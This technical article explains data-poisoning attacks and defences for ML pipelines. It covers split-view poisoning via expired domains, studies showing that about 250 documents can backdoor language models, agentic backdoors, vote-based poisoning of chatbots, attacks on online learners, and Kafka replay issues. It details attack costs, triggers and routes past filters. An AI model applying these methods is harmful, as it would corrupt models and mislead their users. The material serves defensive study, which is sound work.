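Frontrunning works when a publisher distributes a finished copy of the dataset. Publishers of large image datasets often can't do that because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so they release a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. An attacker can change what an address delivers after the publisher has indexed it, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning.

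The easiest way to poison a periodic import is to buy an expired domain. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can register the name and put new files at the old addresses. If a dataset lists captioned images by web address, the captions stay the same, but the attacker now chooses the images that go with them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% (about 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million captioned images.

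Older lists are more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of the images in a face dataset from 2010, but only 0.3% of those in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. Domains can also expire before a list is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, anyone could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether so few images could matter by poisoning their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image classifier on it. For each picture they wanted the model to misclassify, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with copies of that picture. The model put 60% of the targeted pictures in the wrong category the researchers had chosen. In a similar test, a filter for sexual and other unsafe images wrongly flagged 90% of the harmless pictures they had targeted.

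They also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

The defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. The publisher computes a hash for each image while indexing it, and the downloader discards every image that no longer matches. This stops substitution, but it also discards images that a website has merely resized or compressed again. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images, most of them probably harmless. Perceptual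 hashes accept small changes, but an attacker can design an image to pass them.

A matching hash doesn't mean the original data was clean. If an attacker poisons the data just before a snapshot, the publisher computes the hash from the poisoned version and every later check succeeds. Hashes protect data only after the publisher has copied it, so publishers can hold recent changes out of the snapshot to protect against bad ones made shortly before it.

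A company that imports files from a few suppliers can usually keep the files themselves, so it doesn't have to download them again later. This is harder for the publishers of web datasets.

### What publishers and Wikimedia have changed

Six of the ten datasets now come with SHA-256 cryptographic hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to turn it on. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users care more about accuracy than security. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

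In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published guidance titled *AI Data Security*. It warns of both attacks, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*. BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI* lists the guidance's remedies as hash checks, regular re-scraping by dataset curators, and certification by data and model providers. Re-scraping can remove expired addresses from a list, but each pass creates a new snapshot that an attacker can frontrun.

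Wikimedia has also changed its dumps, though mainly for reliability. The Wikimedia Phabricator ticket *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) describes a new export system and the end of the mid-month dumps. Wikimedia now discourages use of the old system's full-history files, but the old system still produces the file most useful for training, which holds the current text of all articles. The accompanying database tables, previously published on the 1st and 20th, now come out only on the 1st, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*.

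The announced changes do not include random ordering or a hold. An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two, but the date is still public. A poisoned article also stays in the newest dump for a month, up from 9 to 19 days. The 6.5% estimate describes the old process and may not apply to the new export.

Wikimedia publishes checksums (hashes of whole files) with its dumps, but these can also be faulty. In September 2025, a user reported on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025) that one of the checksum files for the English dump was 476 bytes, down from 124 kilobytes the previous month. An import job should stop when a checksum is missing or incomplete, because skipping the check removes its protection when something has gone wrong.

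A team that trains on Wikipedia can filter out reverted edits itself, without waiting for Wikimedia to introduce a hold. Every article's edit history is public, with exact times. The team can download the dump, wait a day, and find the articles where editors have since reverted an edit made just before the snapshot. It can then use the corrected text for those articles.

### Whether a large import dilutes poison

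Twenty forged payments are hard to spot among the 207,000 in a nightly import. Training on so many genuine payments may also reduce the forged ones' influence on the model, depending on what the attacker wants.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained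 the trigger.

They measured success by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, which is how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. The table shows approximate results with 250 poisoned documents, read from the chart in Anthropic's own account of the study.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
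|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, yet the attack worked on all of them. The smallest model, with the highest poisoned share, was the least affected. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and again the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share.

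The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

One likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model little evidence against the association it has learned. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

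Dilution does help against attacks that try to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text increased. The result roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, *ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For a given model and amount of training, cutting the poisoned share tenfold cuts the damage by a factor of 10^*a*. An attacker who wants to cause general damage therefore has to supply more bad data as the import grows, but an attacker who wants a simple backdoor may not need to.

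### What the 250-document result leaves open

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and does limited harm. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and those models hadn't gone through the full later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made the model switch languages weakened slowly as training continued on clean text. The figure of 250 applies to language models and can't be used to estimate how many forged payments would corrupt a fraud model.

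The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a random web page would be included. It simulates the attack on stored copies of pages and applies the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
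| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives extraction of the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| **All three** | **0.13%** |

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would succeed about 4% of the time. Even 0.13% of a web crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia has in Dolma 3, where it makes up 0.067% of the documents.

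The filters remove nearly 95% of the pages that reach them, although they are designed to improve quality, not to catch attackers. They do little to distinguish poisoned pages, since pages with ordinary comments pass only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

Evidence is mixed on whether later training removes the effects of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. More of the effect remained in the smallest model.

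*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for backdoors in AI agents, which can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor survived later training on clean data and was stronger in larger models. The results may differ because the researchers planted different behaviors. Ordinary fine-tuning affects how a model answers everyday questions, including questions about companies, but it may never affect the model's response to a specific trigger.

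Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, one version of the attack worked on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, it worked on 1.4%, a weak effect on this more complex behaviour. That result comes from a single training run and counts a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so the test can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share.

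### Inspecting a complete, fixed set

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned data first and the defender can then examine it. Periodic imports help the defender do this because the whole dataset is available before training starts and doesn't change during inspection.

The team can examine all the records from one supplier together, run statistical checks on the full batch, and remove anything suspicious before a model trains on it. It can also compare the import with the previous one. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same web page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. In the bank's case, comparing two nights' copies would show that a shop had turned into a pharmacy overnight, and someone could investigate before the next training run.

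If researchers describe a new kind of trigger six months later, the team can also search for it in the stored set, which contains everything the current model learned from. This works well for gibberish but less well for poison written as ordinary prose, which, as Hu and colleagues point out, gives filters little to detect.

Testing the finished model can't replace inspecting the data. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability because those tests don't contain the trigger.

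The inspection only helps if the model trains on exactly the data that the team inspected. If one job checks the supplier's files at 01:00 and another downloads them again for training at 02:00, an attacker can replace the files in between, which is split-view poisoning. The import should save one copy and record its hash, and the training job should verify the hash of that copy before training on it.

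## Poisoned data in continuous streams

A model that learns online changes soon after each record arrives, so the team can't inspect a finished set of records before training, as it could with a nightly import. An attacker who can query the model can also send a few false records, see how the predictions change and choose the next records accordingly. With a nightly import, the attacker would see the effect of false records only once a day. But the attacker doesn't know which genuine records will come next, and those may undo the damage.

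### How one record changes the model

Most online learners use some form of gradient descent. After each record, they compute

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient gives the direction in which the model's error on a record grows fastest, so a step in the opposite direction reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a record influences all later versions of the model. The order of records therefore affects the model, and some attacks only reorder clean data.

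A running mean is the simplest case. If a system predicts every payment with a single number and counts half the squared difference as its error, then a learning rate of 0.01 gives

new mean = old mean + 0.01 × (new record − old mean)

Suppose a filter rejects records more than 3 standard deviations from the current mean. The mean moves 1% of the way to each new record, and the standard deviation is fixed.

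An attacker sends 100 records, each exactly at the filter's upper limit of 3 standard deviations above the mean. Each record raises the mean by 1% of that distance, or 0.03 standard deviations, and the limit rises with it, so the next record can be slightly higher. After 100 records, the mean has risen by 3 standard deviations and the filter has rejected nothing. In a daily batch of a million records, 100 records that lie 3 standard deviations above the mean shift it by 100 × 3 / 1,000,000, or 0.0003 standard deviations, which is one ten-thousandth of the shift in the stream.

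Clean records gradually reverse the shift. On average, each one removes 1% of what remains, so about 37% is left after 100 clean records (0.99 to the power of 100) and less than 1% after 500. A lower learning rate slows both the corruption and the recovery. At a rate of 0.001, the same 100 poisoned records shift the mean by only 0.3 standard deviations, but 90% of that shift remains after 100 clean records.

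### When the stream doesn't recover

The 37% figure applies only if the filter accepts every clean record. But after the attack, the filter accepts only records between 0 and 6 standard deviations above the original mean. If clean records follow a normal distribution, it rejects the half below the original mean, which would pull the shifted mean down most. About 55% of the shift then remains after 100 clean records.

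A longer attack makes this much worse. The table gives approximate averages for the same filter.

| Poisoned records | Shift (standard deviations) | Clean records the filter then accepts | Clean records needed to halve the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 93% | 75 |
| 100 | 3 | 50% | 110 |
| 150 | 4.5 | 7% | 400 |
| 200 | 6 | 0.1% | more than 9,000 |

Once poisoned records have moved the mean well beyond the filter's width, the filter rejects genuine records as outliers, which keeps the mean from returning to its true value. Every poisoned record was within the limit when it arrived, so a log of rejected records would show no sign of the attack until the filter began to reject genuine ones. A sudden rise in rejections is therefore worth setting an alarm for.

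The mean also doesn't recover if the attack never stops. If one record in ten is poisoned and sits at the filter's limit, the mean settles about a third of a standard deviation too high. If more than about a third of the records are poisoned, the clean ones that pass the filter can't offset them, and the mean keeps rising.

Clean records may also be too rare to correct a poisoned model. A shop with five payments a week needs 20 weeks to supply 100 records. Clean records also do little against a backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary data, because they contain no examples that would correct the model's response to it.

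### Damage at the end and damage throughout

The best time for an attacker to poison a stream depends on when the model is in use. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguish two cases. In the "semi-online" case, the model learns from the stream and goes into use only afterwards, so the attacker tries to maximise the damage *f*(*w*<sub>T</sub>) done by the final weights. In the "fully online" case, the model makes predictions while it learns, as when a fraud model scores payments during training, so the attacker tries to maximise the damage *f*(*w*<sub>t</sub>) summed over every step *t* of the stream.

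Wang and Chaudhuri attacked simple linear classifiers on streams of 400 records, including emails and images of handwritten digits. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could change a limited number of records, keeping their values within a fixed range. The researchers compared a constant learning rate with rates that fell slowly (as 1/√*t*) or quickly (as 1/*t*), where *t* is the number of records processed so far.

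When only the final model counted and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the strongest attacks changed records near the end, which left few clean records to undo them. When the learning rate fell quickly, they changed records near the start. At record 100, a rate that falls as 1/*t* is a hundredth of its initial value, so later clean records can hardly correct an early error. In the fully online case, early changes usually did the most damage because they affected more predictions. One successful strategy changed some records at the start to teach the model something false and others at regular intervals to reinforce it.

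The attacks did the most damage when the learning rate fell quickly, and the semi-online case was easier to attack than the fully online one. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that both results occur because the model ends up depending heavily on a few records. They suggest predicting with the average of many recent versions of the weights, but didn't test this. In the running-mean example, averaging the latest 500 means would keep the error below 1 standard deviation if the filter accepted all clean records, though traces of the attack would last hundreds of records longer.

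### Attacking without knowing the future

Few attackers know the whole stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, show that they hardly need to. They treat the attack as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. At each step, the attacker sees the current model and the incoming record, decides how to alter the record, and pays

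cost = *λ* × (distance of the model from the attacker's target) + (size of the alteration)

*λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to reaching the target relative to keeping alterations small. The attacker tries to minimize the total penalty over time, with later penalties counting slightly less.

The attacker uses the records seen so far to simulate a plausible sequence of future records and works out the best series of alterations to them. The attacker then makes only the first alteration and plans again when the next genuine record arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control and use it in cars and chemical plants.

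Zhang and colleagues tried several strategies on a small artificial problem with a stream of 500 records.

| Strategy | Total cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Minimise the cost of the current step only | 3,372 |
| Plan ahead from past records | 1,265 |
| Plan with full knowledge of the future | 1,256 |

An attacker that planned ahead without knowing future records had a total cost less than 1% higher than one that knew them. On ten real datasets, the planning attacker matched the all-knowing one in all seven cases where it planned 80 records ahead. It made large changes to the data early to move the model, then small ones to keep it there. In several tests, the attacker's total cost was higher than with no attack for roughly the first 50 of 300 records. A defender may therefore have the best chance of noticing such an attack near its start.

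This attacker is stronger than an ordinary user, who can't alter other people's records. Changing every record in a stream requires control of the broker or the path to it. Planning the attack was also slow, taking up to 24 hours for 300 records on a desktop processor, or nearly five minutes a record. But Zhang and colleagues also trained an attack policy in advance on 1,000 earlier records. This policy needed no further planning during the attack and did nearly as well on most of the datasets.

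### Batch size and learning rate

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, calculate where a sustained attack on the labels eventually leaves a model. They describe the model's position with a number *d*, which is 0 if the model agrees with the correct labels and 1 if it has fully adopted the attacker's target. A parameter *C* is the cost of altering labels, so a strong attack has a low *C*. For a linear model that learns from very large batches, the position settles at

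*d* = 1 / (*C* + 1)

If the attacker wants every answer reversed, accuracy stays at 100% until *d* reaches 0.5 and then drops to zero. Below 0.5, the attack shrinks the model's weights but doesn't change their direction, so the model still classifies every case correctly; above 0.5, the direction reverses. A team that monitors only accuracy might therefore not notice an attack that has brought *d* close to 0.5. In experiments with image classifiers, the drop was less abrupt but still steep.

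With batches of *P* records, the position is on average

*d* = 1 / (*C* × *P*/(*P* + 2) + 1)

| Records per batch | Position *d* when *C* = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.505 |
| Very large | 0.50 |

The same attack moves the model further when records arrive one at a time, because the attacker in this calculation must alter all labels in a batch by the same amount but can tailor the alteration to a label that arrives alone. If the attacker can adjust each label separately, *d* is 0.75 for every batch size. Micro-batches alone therefore do not protect against someone who can tailor individual records.

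Clean data in the batch helps more. If the attacker controls a share *ρ* of each large batch, *C* in the first formula becomes *C*/*ρ*. When *C* = 1, an attacker who controls a tenth of the labels moves the model only 9% of the way to the target.

These formulas assume a small learning rate, and the rate doesn't appear in them. A lower rate gives the defender more time because the model takes longer to reach the same position, but it doesn't reduce the eventual damage if the attack continues. It does help against an attacker with a limited number of records, as in the running-mean example.

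Margiotta and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker who looks only one step ahead can do almost as well as one who knows the future, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues (2019). This is probably because the two short-sighted attackers valued that step differently. The 2019 attacker optimized only for the immediate step, while the 2023 attacker gave the next step extra weight to represent its long-term effect. An attacker who gets that weight right needs little computing power, so defenders can't rely on attacks being slow to plan.

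### Filters that the attacker can't move

The filter in the running-mean example fails because it follows the mean. If its centre were fixed at the original mean, it would accept the attacker's records only up to 3 standard deviations above that mean. A hundred records at that limit would shift the running mean by 1.9 standard deviations instead of 3, and no number of them could shift it by more than 3. After the attack, the filter would still accept nearly all clean records, so the mean would recover.

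Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied fixed filters for a classifier with two classes. For the two filters that depend on the data, they set the limits using a clean dataset that the attacker couldn't change. They compared three main designs:

- A size filter rejects records whose features are too large overall.
- A centroid filter rejects records too far from the average of the class on their label.
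- A "Slab" filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. It would reject a payment labelled as genuine if it lay too far towards the typical fraud, but it would ignore differences that have nothing to do with fraud.

The size filter is always weak. The researchers proved that a simple attack can bring the model close to any chosen target despite the filter, and that each tenfold improvement in precision takes a fixed number of extra records. The other two filters can fail in the same way if their limits are loose. If the limits are tight enough that no acceptable record pulls the model towards the target, the attack fails however many records it uses. Between these cases, the result depends on the data and the target.

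Slab was the strongest filter overall. In some tests, it made the target unreachable while accepting 70% to 80% of clean records. Losing the other 20% to 30% is too much for some pipelines.

Wang and colleagues also tested models in continuous use, poisoning a tenth of the stream at random positions. Filtering limits that kept 70% or 90% of clean records usually gave the lowest error. Tighter limits removed too much of the data the model needed to learn from, and looser ones let the poisoned records take effect quickly.

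Whether clean records counteract poisoned ones depends on how much information each clean record contains. Wang and colleagues prove this with two artificial tasks, both with a tenth as many poisoned records as clean ones and only the size filter in place. In the first, a single feature in each record reveals the answer, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean records. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each clean record contains information about only one, so the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean records. The experiments showed a similar pattern. Film reviews, which have many features and subtle differences, were the easiest data to attack, and a small medical dataset was the hardest.

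These results apply to logistic regression, a simple linear model, and to data whose general pattern stays the same. If customers' behaviour changes, a fixed filter will start to reject genuine records. A team then has to reset the filter with recent data that someone has checked, because automatic updates would let the attacker move it again.

### How much poisoning still allows learning

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies models that learn from a sequence of datasets, such as one a day, without keeping the old ones. It examines when such a model can converge despite poisoned data. A model converges if its excess error approaches zero as it sees more data. The methods analysed limit how much each new dataset can change the model.

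| Datasets poisoned | Size of each attack | Effect on the data | Can the model converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Pushes in a consistent direction | No guarantee |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Any | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Any | Yes, if the system compares successive updates |
| A constant share | Limited | Adds noise that averages zero | Yes, and faster with a defence that protects sensitive features |

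"Limited" means that the allowed size of an attack grows more slowly than the number of datasets. "No guarantee" means that in some cases none of these methods can ensure convergence, but such an attack may still fail.

Poisoned records that keep pushing the data slightly in one direction are the most troubling case for a stream, because they can look like real change. For example, a group of customers might dispute a few legitimate payments every day. A running mean is also vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. If 10% of incoming records are always poisoned, adding more data never removes the resulting error.

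Hu and Duan propose checking each pair of successive updates when attacks are few but large. The check removes the influence of earlier datasets and measures how much the last two updates disagree. If the disagreement is unusually large, the system discards both updates, because it can't tell which dataset was poisoned. The remaining error is at most proportional to *K*²/*T*, where *K* is the number of poisoned datasets and *T* is the total number. If the number of poisoned datasets doubles, the system therefore needs four times as many datasets in total for the same guarantee.

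In tests on two image collections, Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 datasets. The check caught every attack, and accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. On one collection, accuracy without the defence stayed deceptively stable during the attacks, while the disagreement score rose sharply. The proof covers only linear models, attacks on labels, and datasets that all follow the same underlying rule. A pipeline whose data changes for legitimate reasons would need a threshold that allows for those changes, which also makes attacks harder to detect.

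### Adversarial training on device traffic

Another possible defence is adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the training data to teach the model to cope with them. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested it on five continually updated learners that detect attacks in traffic from connected devices. The poisoning attacks either reversed labels or added random noise to the features. The defence made another altered copy of each training batch, using the same method as the attack, and trained the learners on both the batch and the copy.

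Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for reversed labels without the defence, then with it. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of cases the model finds), and 1 is a perfect score.

| Learner | No poison | 40% of labels reversed | 100% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.914 → 0.006 | 0.914 → 0.006 | 0.006 → 0.006 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0.911 → 0.550 | 0.259 → 0.409 | 0.006 → 0.661 |
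| Streaming Random Patches | 0.911 → 0.124 | 0.391 → 0.191 | 0.049 → 0.904 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.914 → 0.914 | 0.914 → 0.006 | 0.006 → 0.778 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.914 → 0.133 | 0.860 → 0.064 | 0.006 → 0.006 |

Adversarial training lowered the scores of four of the five learners on unpoisoned data, three of them drastically. It also lowered four of the five scores when 40% of labels were reversed. Nwokoye and colleagues emphasise the 0.904 in the last column and conclude that the results support adversarial training, but the rest of the table is evidence against it.

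The defence probably scores well at 100% because the attack has reversed every label, so reversing them again gives the model a correctly labelled copy of the data. When there has been no attack, the same step adds a wrongly labelled copy of every record. A real defender doesn't know which situation applies, and an attacker is unlikely to reverse every label.

The scores without poison are also less impressive than they look, because about 94% of the test records belong to one class. A program that always guesses that class gets an F1 of 0.914. Three of the undefended learners scored exactly 0.914, so they may not have learned to detect anything. Under label attacks, every defended learner scored below 0.914.

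Random noise barely hurt four of the five undefended learners, so it was a weak test of the defence. The exception was Leveraging Bagging, whose F1 fell from 0.909 to 0.709 when noise affected 40% of records, but was 0.921 with the defence. When noise affected every record, all five undefended learners scored at least 0.914. The best scored 0.937, compared with 0.933 for the best defended learner. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and tests of statistical significance to future work, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

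The experiment also included drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when a model's errors change over time. In the label attacks, none of the alarms coincided with a poisoned record, even when every training label was reversed. That seems impossible if the detectors ran on the training records, so they may have run on separate test data. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to use drift alarms to locate poisoned records.

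### Poisoning through users' votes

Many chatbots ask users to vote responses up or down, and developers can train on these votes. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who supplies complete training examples, including the responses and which one is better. This attacker is a data supplier, since ordinary users can't write the chatbot's responses. Poisoned examples amounting to 1% to 5% of the data were enough to make a language model mention a chosen company or group more often, in a positive or negative light. In most tests, one round of training at least doubled how often it did so.

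*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an ordinary user can get around this limit. The user asks the model to flip a coin to choose between a true answer and a false one that the user wants it to learn, such as the claim that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in Africa. Whenever the model gives the false answer, the user votes for it. The developer later trains on the votes and releases the changed model to everyone.

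The coin flip matters because the method can only reinforce answers the model already gives. If the model never gave the false answer, no one could vote for it, and if it always did, training would change little. GPT-5, which is much stronger than the models the researchers trained, gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, so the first step isn't limited to small models.

The main experiments trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, 200 of which were poisoned. The rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

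When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the wag, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. The rate rose to 65% if the attacker also added a question such as "What is a Wag?" to each prompt. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the effect of the poisoned votes. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. As with backdoors planted in pretraining data, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

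The attack was much weaker when the model gave open-ended answers. False facts didn't appear in them after training on up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to spread. After training with 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs turned off a check that protects internet connections from interception. This is probably because the model could already produce this shortcut and training only had to make it more frequent, whereas a new fact has to override what the model learned earlier.

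The paper also describes the attack as comparable under DPO, a training method that uses pairs of better and worse responses. But its DPO figures are much lower, with the false statement chosen in 11% of multiple-choice tests and given in 5% of open-ended answers.

The results depend on how a company uses feedback. Hillel and colleagues assume that the company trains directly on votes, keeps the coin-flip prompts, and doesn't limit how many votes one person contributes. They also simulated the feedback instead of attacking a live service. A developer could weaken the attack by capping each account's share of the training data or by removing prompts that dictate the possible answers. But 100 votes are few enough that an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

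The time between a vote and its effect on the model depends on how often the model is updated. A company that collects votes for months can look for unusual groups of them before training on them. Some products, such as the coding tool Cursor, train on users' interactions much more often.

### False live inputs

On the prediction path, false data can have an effect within minutes, with no training at all.

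In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published *Google Maps Hacks*, a video of a walk through the city with 99 second-hand smartphones in a handcart. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the speed of phones on the road, and these were all moving at walking pace. The map changed a nearly empty street from green to red, the colour for a traffic jam, which could have diverted drivers. Google replied that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in some countries but could not yet reliably recognise travel by wagon.

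Each phone sent a real position and a real speed, so a check on individual records would have found nothing wrong. The false assumption was that each phone represented a vehicle. If five cars pass at 50 km/h while 99 phones move at 4 km/h, the average of all reports is about 6 km/h. The median, which often protects against a few extreme values, is 4 km/h because the slow phones are the majority. If the system counts phones that move together as one vehicle, the average becomes about 42 km/h.

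Slower ingestion would have made this attack harder, because a map that updated once a day would have mixed the walk with a day's ordinary traffic. But that map would have been useless to a driver trying to avoid a real jam. A live system has to accept recent data quickly, so its main protection has to be a limit on how much one person or device can influence the result.

With a ten-minute average, the false jam disappears from the live map ten minutes after the cart leaves. But if the system also saves its inputs for training, a model that learns usual speeds from past traffic could still predict a jam on that street at the same time the following week.

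## Replayed, duplicated and reordered data

The phones in Weckert's handcart sent true readings, but their number caused harm. A replay can do similar harm with one genuine record or file by resending it so that it counts twice or passes for new. Format checks and signatures alone don't stop a replay, because the copy is identical to a record that has already passed them.

### What repetition does to a model

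A training job usually minimises the sum of the errors on its examples, so an example that appears *k* times carries *k* times the weight. Suppose a night's import contains 200 fraudulent transactions, ten of them at one petrol station. If each of those ten arrives 20 times, the petrol station accounts for 200 of 390 fraud examples, or 51% instead of 5%.

An online learner updates separately on each copy of a duplicated record. With the running mean from the previous section and a learning rate of 0.01, 50 copies in a row move the mean about 40% of the way to that record's value.

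Duplicates can also inflate test scores. If a job splits its data at random into training and test sets, copies of one payment can end up in both, so the model is tested on a payment it was trained on. During prediction, a payment that arrives four times looks like a burst of four payments, which might be enough to block the card.

Replaying an old record as if it were new trains the model on an outdated pattern. Suppose thieves used to test stolen cards at petrol stations but now test them in gift-card shops. If someone replays last year's fraud reports and the pipeline dates records by when they arrive, the model will keep flagging petrol station purchases.

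### How duplicates arise in a stream

A lost reply can create a duplicate record. For example, a shop's terminal sends a payment and the broker appends it to the log, but the connection fails before the confirmation reaches the terminal. The terminal cannot determine whether the payment arrived. According to an early Apache Kafka proposal, it can retry and risk a duplicate, or give up and risk losing the record.

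Under at-least-once delivery, a reader that crashes and restarts can repeat records too.

Operators also repeat data on purpose by moving a reader back to an old offset. Apache Kafka's documentation describes this as an essential feature, which lets them, for example, reprocess data after fixing a bug. But an intruder who can reset the offset can make a training job train on last week's data again without sending any records.

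The way to detect a duplicate record depends on what caused it. A reader that restarts or rewinds gets the same record at the same offset, so a list of processed offsets is enough to identify the duplicate. If a sender submits a payment twice, however, the log stores it at two different offsets, and only its content or an identifier can show that the two records are the same payment.

### What exactly-once processing covers

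*KIP 98 Exactly Once Delivery and Transactional Messaging* (Gustafson, Junqueira and colleagues) describes how Kafka uses message numbers to recognise its own resends. Each new sender gets a new ID and numbers its messages from zero in each log. The broker accepts a message only if its number is one higher than the last, and rejects any lower number as a duplicate. If the number is too high, messages are missing, and the sender must treat this as a fatal error.

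Suppose sender 7 has just sent a payment as message 41.

| Event | Sender ID | Number | Broker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment arrives | 7 | 41 | Accepts it |
| Kafka's own sending software retries | 7 | 41 | Rejects it as a duplicate |
| The shop's program submits the payment again | 7 | 42 | Accepts it |
| The sender restarts, then submits it again | 8 | 0 | Accepts it |
| An attacker with permission to write submits a captured copy | 9 | 0 | Accepts it |

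The broker detects duplicates by comparing sequence numbers, not record contents, so it rejects only those created by the producer's automatic retries. Apache Kafka's *Class KafkaProducer&lt;K,V&gt;* warns that Kafka can't remove the duplicate if an application resends a record itself, and that the guarantee against duplicates holds only within a single producer session. If a send fails even after all retries, the page recommends shutting down the producer and checking whether the last message appears in the log twice.

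Kafka's transactions save a program's output and reading position together. They also use an ID that survives restarts, so a restarted sender can finish or cancel whatever was left incomplete before the restart, but they don't compare the contents of messages. When a new sender connects with the same ID, Kafka shuts out the old one, so an intruder with permission to use the ID could disconnect the genuine sender.

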